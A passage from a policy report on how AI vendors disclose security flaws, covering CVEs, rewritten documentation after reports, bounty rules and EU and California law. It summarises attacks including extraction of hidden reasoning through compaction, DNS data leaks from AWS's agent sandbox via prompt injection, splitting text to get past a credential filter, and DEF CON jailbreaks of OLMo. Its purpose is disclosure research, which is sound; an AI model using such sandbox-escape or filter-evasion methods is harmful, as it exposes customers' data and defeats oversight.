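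OpenAI had a stronger case for not disclosing a flaw in compaction, which uses a model to compress a long conversation into a shorter, encrypted form. OpenAI's models reason through a problem before they answer, and the company hides that reasoning partly so that rivals can't train their own models on it. In August 2026 the security company Xint found that it could make compaction copy the hidden reasoning, and then get older models to repeat the copy as readable text. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026). Xint described the fix as undisclosed.

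Xint extracted reasoning only from its own requests and didn't claim it could reach another customer's. The flaw therefore harmed OpenAI, and developers had nothing to change or investigate. Other AI companies had more to gain from a notice. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an earlier attack on hidden reasoning had worked against Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Xint warned that any server-side step that reads hidden reasoning and follows a user's instructions might leak it. Those companies could learn this from Xint's post, published three days after the fix.

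### Whether practice changed after April 2026

When Guan published Comment and Control in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a CVE for it. Anthropic's and Google's coding agents have since received CVEs. CVE-2026-54316, listed in June, covers a way to get data out of Claude Code through a website that its page-reading tool could contact without asking the user. Google's Gemini CLI had CVE-2026-12537 by August.

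At Anthropic, this practice predates Guan's criticism, although it looks like a response to it. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* tracks 50 CVEs for Claude products, including flaws from 2025 for which Anthropic published advisories under Claude Code's own name. Anthropic already had a routine for announcing flaws in Claude Code, but it didn't apply that routine to Comment and Control and applied it only partly to the sandbox. For the second sandbox bypass, the reason may be that Anthropic's own staff had found the flaw first. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes flaws that its standard internal processes discover, though the CVE rules make no such distinction.

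Anthropic recently became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Its scope covers services as well as software, so it can now issue CVEs for hosted products, as Microsoft does. OpenAI's handling of the compaction flaw in October was consistent with the policy it had published eleven months earlier.

A broader count would be stronger evidence than these few cases, but the available one is very small. OWASP's round-up of AI security incidents from early 2026 covers eight incidents, and only one had a CVE. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true share with a CVE could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. But OWASP chose incidents it thought worth writing about. Incidents can also involve stolen passwords or misuse, which no CVE would cover. The count is decent evidence that someone who followed only the CVE list would have missed most of what OWASP considered important that quarter,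 but very weak evidence of how often vendors withhold CVEs.

### When a CVE isn't enough

Vendors can fairly say that most CVEs are never exploited. Expel examined more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. Each notice also takes customers' time. These are good reasons for filters like Microsoft's, but a vendor can't reliably predict which flaws attackers will use, and customers can't rank a flaw they don't know about.

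Publishing a CVE doesn't ensure that users install the fix. One component of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, takes the settings a user supplies for an MCP server and runs them as code. This flaw has an identifier (CVE-2025-59528), a public advisory and a fix, but Expel still lists a 90% probability that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. That suggests enough systems remain unpatched to make attacks worthwhile, although attackers can also try the flaw on updated systems.

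Gaps in scanner coverage may be part of the explanation. Expel checked whether the three big scanner makers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published a test for each of the leading flaws in ten AI products. Coverage was 100% for LangFlow, 44% for Claude and 33% for Flowise. The last two figures match four and three out of nine possible tests (three flaws and three scanners), so one more test would raise either by 11 points. True coverage may be higher, because Expel counted only one family of Tenable's tests and Qualys rarely publishes its tests. Flowise owners who miss the notice have little other protection, because older versions accepted anyone on the network unless the owner had turned on a login.

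## Documentation rewritten after a report

A vendor that publishes a CVE or an advisory admits that its product failed to do what it should. It can also respond to a reported flaw by changing its description of what the product should do.

Suppose a vendor promises in its manual that a program can't reach the internet, and a researcher shows that it can. HackerOne's definition of a vulnerability depends on an expressed security policy, so this counts as one. If the vendor then leaves the program unchanged but rewrites the manual to promise only limited access, the next person to report the same behaviour is describing a product that works as documented, and a reviewer can close the report as informative. The CVE rules also count breaches of an implicit policy, so the second reporter could argue that the product's name still implies isolation, but that is harder to establish than a promise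 written in the manual.

### Judging a model against its documentation

People often can't tell whether a language model's false answer is part of its normal error rate or a sign of something worse. In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed checking the behaviour against the model's documentation, and defined a "flaw" as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried the idea that August on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

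The organisers wrote a new model card, a document that sets out a model's purpose, test results and limits. They deliberately overstated its claims to give participants something to disprove. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card. Successful reports could change the card, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

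The main disputes were about evidence. Many participants submitted a single prompt that had produced harmful output. The panel replied that a probabilistic model will sometimes fail, and that one failure doesn't show a systematic departure from the card. This frustrated one security engineer in particular. The panel compromised by paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstrated pattern. It then received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. This frustrated the engineer again, but after several discussions with the panel he produced systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350.

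Several arrangements made these rulings easier to accept. Volunteers took the participants' side in talks with the panel. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures. The panel also found a mistake of its own. OLMo's safety filter was set to ask the model to refuse harmful requests, although the filter could have refused them itself. Some of the jailbreaks therefore exposed how the organisers had connected the filter to the model, which participants couldn't see.

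Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card's broad claims could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out that use, but the edit did not stop OLMo from answering legal questions. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed briefs citing invented cases, though they seem to overestimate how many lawyers read model cards.

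Still, people at DEF CON knew what had prompted the edit, and the organisers published a comparison of the card before and after. Commercial vendors also have a reason to promise little in their cards, since that gives people who report flaws fewer claims to contradict.

McGregor and colleagues suggest that vendors list the uses they approve as well as those they forbid. This would help customers, but a vendor with a short enough list could decline almost any report by saying it concerns an unsupported use. Their advice on forbidden uses is harder to misuse in this way because it includes a change to the product. If an organisation can't judge reports about some use, they say, it should consider prohibiting that use and also training the model to refuse it.

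### Four kinds of edit

Edits to documents differ in what they leave users knowing.

| Edit | What users learn | What users don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A warning added | That a risk exists, and perhaps how to reduce it | How long it has existed, and whether anyone has demonstrated an attack |
| A promise narrowed or removed | What the vendor promises now | That it used to promise more, so systems built on the old promise may be unsafe |
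| A bounty programme's scope changed | Very little, unless they read rules meant for researchers | Whether flaws of the excluded kind remain in the product |
| A past statement altered without a mark | Nothing | That the vendor ever said anything else |

Anthropic added a warning that its code reviewer wasn't hardened against prompt injection. Readers take a past statement, such as a dated announcement or release note, as a record of what the vendor said that day. Silently altering one is the worst of these edits, because a researcher who quoted the original accurately will seem to have made it up. None of the vendors discussed so far is known to have done this. But product manuals often carry no dates, and a vendor that narrows a promise in an undated manual can leave a researcher in much the same position.

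### How AWS redefined its sandbox

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter lets an agent run code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. Customers can put the interpreter in "Sandbox mode", which AWS used to describe as providing "complete isolation with no external network access", according to Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*.

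Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust found that code in the sandbox could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into addresses. A lookup travels to whoever runs the domain, so a program can send out data by hiding it in the names it looks up, and can receive commands in the replies. An attacker would first need to get code into the sandbox, perhaps through a prompt injection in an uploaded file. The timeline comes from BeyondTrust (2026).

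| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | McQuade reports the leak, which initially scores 8.1 |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces a full demonstration and acknowledges the impact |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS says it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a better one |
| 23 December | AWS says it won't fix the leak and will change the description of Sandbox mode |
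| 30 December | AWS scores the leak 7.5 and gives McQuade a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| 15 April | AWS closes the leak |

AWS now described the sandbox as having "limited external network access". VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reported in March that the new description also mentioned DNS resolution explicitly. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed DNS to reach S3, Amazon's file storage. It also thanked McQuade for a report "which prompted us to update our documentation".

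AWS had a reasonable case for changing the documentation. Customers wanted the sandbox to reach S3, and the first fix had evidently caused some problem. While the leak remained, an accurate description was better than a false one. The leak is harder to accept as intended behavior, because AWS had tried to remove it in November and gave it a high severity score a week after deciding to leave it in place.

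AWS then closed the leak 30 days after BeyondTrust published. Publicity may have changed AWS's priorities, or its engineers may have needed until April to find a fix that didn't break anything. Either way, AWS was able to remove the risk it had asked customers to work around.

Sonrai had reported a related problem. Code running inside the sandbox could retrieve its temporary credentials for the customer's AWS account, for use elsewhere. AWS called this expected behaviour and said customers were responsible for limiting what the credentials allowed. In response to the report, it published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which explains that the credentials are available in every network mode.

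That helps customers, who can respond by granting fewer permissions. But Sonrai Security had also found a filter that blocked obvious attempts to reach the credentials, and got past it by splitting up the forbidden text. As with GitHub's filter in Guan's case, the filter suggests that somebody at AWS meant to prevent access that the company later called expected.

Outsiders don't have to accept a vendor's description. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the DNS leak as a hazard and notes that AWS's position "does not negate the plausible future harm". The entry isn't an official OECD view, but its reasoning is right, because AWS's intent doesn't affect whether data could leak.

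### Google's advice on API keys

In Google's case, the old advice became dangerous after the product changed. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify itself to a service. For years Google told developers that its keys weren't secret, and its Google Maps instructions had them paste a key into a web page, where any visitor could read it. That was reasonable because Google used the keys mainly to determine which project to bill.

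Google later let the same keys open the Gemini API, which developers use to access its AI models. If anyone on a project enabled Gemini, strangers could use a key that a colleague had published years earlier for a map to access the project's uploaded files and run up its bill. Google didn't warn the key's owner. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the company Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google.

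Truffle Security reported this on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google ruled that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google changed the report's category on 2 December from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised the severity. By 13 January it was calling the flaw a privilege escalation, where someone gains more access than they should have.

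There is no confirmed evidence that Google let its first ruling stand and rewrote its guidance to say that keys had always needed protection. Leon instead describes a published plan to change the product. New keys made in Google's AI Studio would work only with Gemini, and Google would block leaked keys from using Gemini and notify their owners. Google was still working on the underlying cause in February.

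The old guidance probably helped Truffle Security win the argument, because it's difficult to blame customers for publishing keys when the vendor had told them to. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* also makes the point that the developers had made no mistake. If Google had quietly deleted the instructions before November, the first ruling would have been easier to defend.

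### The Model Context Protocol's security notes

Anthropic declined to change its MCP kits after OX Security's report, but flyingpenguin reports that it "quietly updated" a security file to advise that the components for starting local servers "should be used with caution". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* also describes an updated policy, which it says made developers responsible for securing their code.

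The exact edit is hard to confirm. An unofficial April 2026 copy of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the Python kit contains only instructions for reporting flaws. A July copy of the *Security Policy* for the whole project is much more detailed, but it doesn't contain the words "should be used with caution" either. It states that the channel between an application and a local server "is not a sandbox" and links to a full list of intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities.

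These are different documents, so comparing them doesn't show that anyone rewrote either one. The caution may be in another kit's security file, or in a version that neither copy captured. The two press accounts also may not be independent, since both draw on OX's research. Anthropic or the project likely added a caution in early 2026, but the wording and date are uncertain.

The July text is good documentation in one respect, because developers can hardly misunderstand its statement that the MCP channel isn't a sandbox. AWS, by contrast, kept the name "Sandbox mode" after it had withdrawn the promise of complete isolation.

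### Anthropic's $100 rule

Most vendors treat a change to documentation as a by-product of handling a report. Under the bounty rules Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, however, reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation "will be awarded at our discretion with a $100 bounty".

The amount matches what Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, but this rule can't be shown to have governed his award. The May text is the first version in HackerOne's log of the bounty programme, and the Anthropic disclosure policy that closed the same day set no payments. Anthropic may have had a similar rule in a private programme, or it may have written down an existing practice in May.

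A good argument for the rule is that a report ending in a warning would normally be closed as informative and earn nothing, even though it helped users. A small payment rewards people for pointing out where a manual is misleading, and if the flaw can't be fixed, there may be no other reward to offer. AWS's gift card had the same value, and it may have been more than AWS owed McQuade, since he had reported through a disclosure programme and not a bounty scheme.

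The $100 payment doesn't vary with severity, whereas HackerOne's suggested minimum for a critical AI flaw is $5,000. A vendor that can choose how to classify a flaw therefore saves both money and engineering work by calling it a documented risk instead of a vulnerability. The rule also doesn't specify what happens when a report leads to both a warning and a fix, as Guan's did. Anthropic could remove much of the incentive to reclassify flaws by paying the ordinary bounty whenever a report shows that the product broke a promise in force at the time.

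It already applies that principle to its own rules, under which a flaw remains subject to the policy in effect when someone reported it. If the principle also covered product documentation, a vendor couldn't use a new warning to downgrade the report that prompted it.

To pay the $100, Anthropic also has to know which reports led to which edits. It could add that information in a dated line beside the new warning with very little effort. Currently, the reporter may be the only outsider who knows that a report led to the edit, and under the same rules Anthropic asks reporters to say nothing publicly until it confirms in writing that they may.

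### How to prove an edit

The table gathers the edits for which both an earlier and a later text are known, along with the two doubtful cases.

| Document | Earlier text | Later text | Date of change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's model card | Could be read as supporting legal advice | Rules out legal advice | August 2024 | Published comparison |
| AWS's description of Sandbox mode | "No external access" | "Limited external network access" | Between 23 December 2025 and mid-March 2026 | Archived page, researchers' quotations and AWS's own statement |
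| Anthropic's terms for researchers | Best efforts to confirm its plan for a fix "within an established timeline" | No such commitment | 7 May 2026 | HackerOne's policy log |
| MCP security policy | Instructions for reporting | Local channel "is not a sandbox" | Unknown | Copies of two different documents |
| Google's advice on API keys | Keys aren't secret | No correction confirmed | None known | Truffle Security's account |

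A public code repository usually gives the most exact record of changes. It keeps each version of a file with a date, so anyone can see which words changed. Anthropic's warning about the code reviewer is in a README in a public repository, so that file's history is the obvious place to check when the warning was first published. However, the recorded date can be later than the decision, and a repository's owner can overwrite its history. Readers also need to know which file to check. MCP, for example, has one repository for its specification and a separate one for each of its official kits, which cover ten languages.

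Many manuals aren't in a public repository, so researchers rely on archives such as the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. BeyondTrust linked to an archived page to show AWS's old promise. An archived copy proves a page's text only for the day it was saved, so researchers can usually date an edit only to the period between two copies. Sonrai quoted the same promise for a different purpose, which is independent evidence that AWS made it.

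Saved copies can also be hard to interpret. A copy of AWS's *Resource management* page from 27 May 2026 has the new phrase about limited access but doesn't mention DNS. AWS may have removed the reference to DNS after closing the leak in April. But the copy is of a localised version of the page, which may lag behind the main one. It also tells customers to choose between two network modes just above a list of three, which suggests that AWS has updated the page piecemeal.

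Bounty platforms keep the most precise logs. According to HackerOne's, Anthropic edited its old disclosure policy three times in less than two and a half minutes on 7 May 2026. It added a notice above the old text saying that the programme had moved, then labelled the old text as previous, then deleted it. Visitors now see only the notice, but the log preserves the old terms, so readers can compare them with the new ones and find the missing commitment about fixes. The commitment was modest, and nothing suggests that a report prompted the change. Still, a researcher who read that the programme had "moved" would have had little reason to check whether the terms had changed. These logs cover only a programme's rules, and Anthropic's bounty log doesn't include any private rules from before May.

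A log or an archive also can't show why a vendor changed its text. An edit made a month after a report may have been planned long before. The best evidence of the reason is an admission like AWS's, and the next best is correspondence in which the vendor tells the reporter what it will do. Researchers who suspect that a vendor will respond to a report by rewording its documentation would be wise to save the relevant pages before they file.

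### When a warning is enough

Vendors' best argument for these edits is that some risks can't be removed without making the product useless. An agent that reads strangers' text may always be open to some prompt injections. If so, the honest course is to tell people about the risk and let them decide. Guan's own view that a broken sandbox is worse than none supports this.

The argument holds if the people at risk see the warning and can act on it. Sonrai's case comes fairly close to meeting that condition. A customer who learns that code in the sandbox can obtain its credentials can restrict what those credentials allow and keep using the product. Someone choosing a service for the first time is also likely to read the current manual and can choose a different mode.

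An existing customer that set up Sandbox mode in October 2025 had read a promise of complete isolation and had no reason to reread the page in January. Old promises also remain on third-party pages. Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Cheat Sheet* (2025), a study guide last updated three weeks before AWS announced its change of wording, still said in September 2026 that the interpreter had "no external network access". A vendor can't correct every such page, but it can email the customers who use the feature.

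A warning can also direct customers to an option that isn't safe by default. AWS recommended a mode that connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network, and said this provided "complete network isolation". On 26 April 2026, Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* found that this mode still leaked through DNS unless the customer added a separate DNS firewall. AWS's statement did mention controls over DNS, so a careful reader might have added one. But AWS had by then closed the leak in Sandbox mode, so a customer who followed the advice without adding the firewall could have been more exposed to this attack than one who stayed in Sandbox mode.

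Default permissions also affect how much a leak can expose. According to BeyondTrust, the defaults in AWS's starter toolkit let the interpreter read every S3 file store and every stored secret in the customer's account. Advice to grant only the necessary permissions is sound, but many customers will have copied the vendor's example. AWS could reduce the damage from any future leak by making that example stricter, whether or not it can prevent the leak.

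The people who need the warning about MCP may never see it. A security file in a code repository reaches some of the developers who build on the kits, but probably few of the people who install servers from an online marketplace. Nine of the eleven marketplaces OX tried accepted its harmless test version of a malicious server. Two of OX's proposals would have reached more people. One was the option with the alarming name, which would put the warning in the code developers are writing. The other, listed by flyingpenguin, was for marketplaces to require a verified developer to sign a statement of what each server needs.

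Google's keys are the clearest case in which a warning alone would have failed. A key created in Google's cloud console works by default with every service the project has switched on, and the page shows a warning about unauthorised use. Thousands of keys were exposed anyway, including Google's own. Better wording on that page wouldn't have helped someone who had published a key for a map three years earlier, but blocking the leaked keys protects that person even if they never read a new warning.

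## What vendors should have to publish: laws, standards and proposals

No law yet requires an AI vendor to announce that it rewrote a product's documentation because of a security report. European law comes closest, but its rules on publishing flaws don't apply until December 2027. California already requires the largest AI developers to explain changes to one kind of document, but not to documents that describe a product's security.

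### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already using. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to publish the flaws they fix.

The reports go to a national incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that one submission reaches the teams in every member state where the product is sold. The online platform for these reports was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting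 Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

The deadlines under this duty start only once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A flaw alone doesn't trigger the duty, however serious it is. Nobody has reported a theft through Comment and Control or Claude Code's sandbox flaws, so the duty probably wouldn't have applied to them.

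It would fit a case like Ray, where attackers broke into hundreds of installations through a flaw the vendor disputed. The vendor's argument that it had documented the behaviour would count for less under the Act than in a bounty programme, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of what the vendor promised.

The public may never see these reports. The manufacturer must tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, but Addleshaw Goddard reads this as a duty to notify people according to their risk, not to make a public announcement. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT can tell users itself. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

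The 2027 rules require the manufacturer to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects once a security update is available. It must also identify the affected product and help users fix the flaw. In justified cases it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Under these rules Anthropic couldn't have fixed two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox with so little public notice. The rules also make no exception for flaws found by a vendor's own staff, which is how Anthropic said the second one was found.

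But the duty to publish applies only when the vendor releases an update. If a vendor changes only its documentation, there is no fixed vulnerability to announce. The Act requires the user instructions to cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant security risks, so the vendor would have to add a warning. The vendor must also keep the instructions available for at least ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. But the European Union doesn't require vendors to mark or explain changes to the instructions, and it's unclear whether they must keep every superseded version online.

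A warning alone may not satisfy the Act. Vendors must address vulnerabilities in proportion to their risk and ship products with secure default settings. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that manufacturers can't judge risk by their own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A vendor therefore couldn't close a report as an "accepted risk" just because it was willing to accept the risk.

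The same guidance leaves some room for reclassification. If a manufacturer can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. AWS did something like changing the intended purpose when it stopped promising complete isolation. But manufacturers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes people using something called "Sandbox mode" to isolate code.

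National authorities will be able to demand a manufacturer's documentation and order a product off the market. These powers are a much stronger check than mediation by a bounty platform, although a regulator is unlikely to take up a dispute over one closed report.

### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act covers software that people run on their own systems. It also covers the manufacturer's remote processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Software that people use only over the internet is generally outside the Act, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The table shows how these tests are likely to apply to some AI products. These readings aren't official rulings, and the Commission's guidance isn't binding.

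| Product | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a programmer's laptop | Covered, probably with the Anthropic servers it needs | The user installs it, and it can't work without the model |
| Cursor running another company's model | The editor is covered, but probably not the model as part of Cursor | Cursor isn't responsible for the other company's service |
| ChatGPT's phone app | Covered, probably with the OpenAI servers it needs | The user installs the app |
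| ChatGPT in a browser | Not covered, unless it supports a covered product | The user only reaches it remotely |
| AWS's Code Interpreter | Probably not covered | It is a cloud service, and a separate EU law covers large cloud providers |
| The free MCP kits | Uncertain | Open-source software is fully covered only if its supplier makes money from it, which can include money from other services |

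The distinction between installed and hosted software produces odd results. ChatGPhish used links and images that the ChatGPT website displayed. The same flaw would probably be covered in the phone app but not on the website, even though users would see the same false security alert in both.

Products put on the market before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the new duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards, but the duty to report exploited flaws already applies to them. Ordinary security updates usually won't count as substantial modifications, but an update that adds risks not covered by the original assessment might. AI agents often gain new powers, so a vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about which release brought an agent under the publication rules.

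The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law, would let companies report incidents under several laws through one entry point. Addleshaw Goddard expects it to leave the existing thresholds and deadlines unchanged. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but this didn't change the law. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions came next.

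### California's 30-day rule

California's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025).

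SB 53 covers safety frameworks, not product security pages, so it wouldn't have required Anthropic to explain the new warning in its code reviewer's README. Even the framework's cybersecurity section is about protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft or tampering.

SB 53 is still a useful precedent because it requires developers to publish their reasons for material edits. It also has two weaknesses that a rule for product documentation should avoid. The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to decide which edits count. And developers have to publish the new text, but readers who want to compare it with the old text may have to find a copy of the old version themselves.

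### What the voluntary standards ask for

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. Under its 2018 edition, an advisory should include an identifier, a date, the affected products, the impact, the severity, the remedy, credit for the finder, and a revision history showing how the advisory has changed.

A vendor could follow this closely and still rewrite a manual without saying so, because the revision history covers only the advisory. If the vendor decides that a report describes expected behaviour, it may never write an advisory.

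ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 as a baseline for the security of AI systems. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice from January 2025. It distinguishes the developer of an AI system from the operator, the organisation that puts the system into use. Developers should notify operators of security updates, and operators should clearly explain security-relevant updates to users. Operators also have to give users guidance on the system's limitations and how it may fail. Developers and operators both need a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

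This is closer to what users of AI products lack. A new warning that an AI code reviewer can't withstand prompt injection is guidance about a limitation, and arguably a security-relevant update too. But the standard is most naturally read as covering updates to the system, so a vendor could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to an edited page. It also has no provision for publishing the previous wording or the report that prompted the edit. Neither standard binds a vendor that hasn't adopted it, unless a law or contract requires compliance.

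### The proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues made broader proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lagged far behind those in software security, and that developers' own testing couldn't make up for this. Like the organisers of the OLMo event, they used "flaw" to cover more than security vulnerabilities.

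One proposal is a standard report form that every developer would accept. It would record the system and version, the circumstances, the likely harm and how often the flaw occurs. The reporter would also state which expectation the system had violated, citing a document such as the system card or terms of use. This last field would be especially useful when a vendor rewrites its documentation, because the report would preserve the promise in force when the researcher found the flaw.

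Adoption of the form seems limited. Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration, and rejects unproven reports written by AI. It doesn't ask reporters how often an attack works or which promise it breaks.

Longpre and colleagues also wanted developers to run reporting programmes with a wide scope. Vendors have made more progress on this proposal, since Google's AI bounty programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty both opened after the paper came out. Neither company has said the paper prompted its programme, and both programmes still exclude much of what Longpre and colleagues would count as a flaw.

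The third proposal was legal protection, often called a safe harbour, for people who test AI systems in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, but this doesn't count as adopting the proposal, because the promise was already in its policy of 14 February 2025, before the paper came out. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The promise covers research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, so someone who reports a jailbreak to the separate email address can't be sure of the same protection.

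HackerOne's programme records now include a field for an AI-specific safe harbour. That field is blank in the log of Anthropic's May rules, although this may mean only that the edit didn't set it.

The last proposal was a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. This matters more for AI than for most software, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. Guan had to approach three companies about much the same attack. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tells researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation.

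No such centre seems to exist yet. CERT/CC can mediate difficult cases, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a vulnerability in a covered product to a CSIRT or ENISA. But these bodies handle security flaws in general, and they can put mandatory reports ahead of voluntary ones. The idea has gained support from people worried about the number of flaws AI can now find. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, publicised an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort.

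### The terms labs set for others and for themselves

AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, so they write disclosure rules as finders as well as vendors. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws its models find in that software. The table compares this policy with Anthropic's rules for outsiders who report flaws in its own products.

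| Question | Anthropic reports a flaw to someone else | An outsider reports a flaw to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When may the finder publish? | After 30 days for critical and high flaws or 45 for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| What if attackers are using the flaw? | Seven days, with a possible seven more | No separate deadline |
| Who judges the flaw? | Generally the maintainer decides its severity | Anthropic decides whether it exists |
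| What if the vendor doesn't reply? | After 15 days, Anthropic goes to an outside coordinator, then publishes at the deadline | Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but sets no remedy if it doesn't |
| When do full technical details come out? | Generally 30 days after a patch | After Anthropic confirms in writing |

The 30-day and 45-day limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Until then its limit is 90 days. It may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and it may change a deadline in unusual circumstances.

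Anthropic is fairly consistent about severity, since it mostly leaves that judgement to whoever makes the affected product, but control over publication depends on who finds the flaw. When Anthropic finds one, the maintainer can't keep it secret indefinitely by declining to answer. An outsider who reports a flaw to Anthropic has no assurance that Anthropic can't do this. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it gives no date by which it must agree.

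Guan reported the attack on the code reviewer in October 2025. If Anthropic's 90-day limit for other people's software had applied to its own, the details would have been due by the end of January 2026. Under the new 30-day limit for critical flaws, they would have been due by the end of November 2025. Guan published in April 2026. He may have waited for other reasons, since he had also reported the attack to Google and GitHub, but Anthropic could have published an advisory in the meantime.

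Anthropic could argue that its own reports deserve firmer deadlines because a human researcher generally checks each one, while many of the reports it receives from outsiders are wrong. That difference justifies taking time to assess a report, but not open-ended silence once Anthropic has confirmed it. Anthropic can also update its hosted services itself, so it should often need less time to fix a flaw than the volunteer maintainers it reports to.

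Anthropic originally required the organisations testing its Mythos model to keep the flaws they found confidential, at the request of participants, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. After criticism, Anthropic let the organisations share their findings with other companies, government agencies, journalists and the public, provided they disclosed responsibly. Its bounty rules still place a similar restriction on outside reporters.

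OpenAI's outbound policy, published in June 2025, set no fixed deadline for other vendors by default. For flaws in its own products, OpenAI has asked researchers to keep the details confidential until it authorises their release. It aims to do so within 90 days. This is only a target, but a reporter can tell when OpenAI has missed it.

Google is the most even-handed of the three. Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then usually allows 30 more for users to install the fix. In 2015 the team said it applied its deadline to Google's products too. In its bounty rules, Google asks outsiders to give reasonable notice before they publish, but doesn't require them to get written permission. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline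 expires, but leaves out the technical details.

### A public record of a documentation change

A vendor could adapt Project Zero's trial to tell users that a report prompted an edit, without explaining the attack. It could publish a short record beside the edited text, giving the old and new wording, the reason for the edit and what users should do. Most of the record's other fields could come from ISO's list for advisories.

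The table is an illustrative example of such a record for Anthropic's warning about Claude Code Security Review. Anthropic hasn't published one, and the entries come from the public accounts of the case.

| Field | Entry when the warning appeared | Added once the researcher had published |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 (Anthropic to supply the day) | 15 April 2026 |
| Old text | Anthropic to quote the earlier wording, or state that there was no warning | No change |
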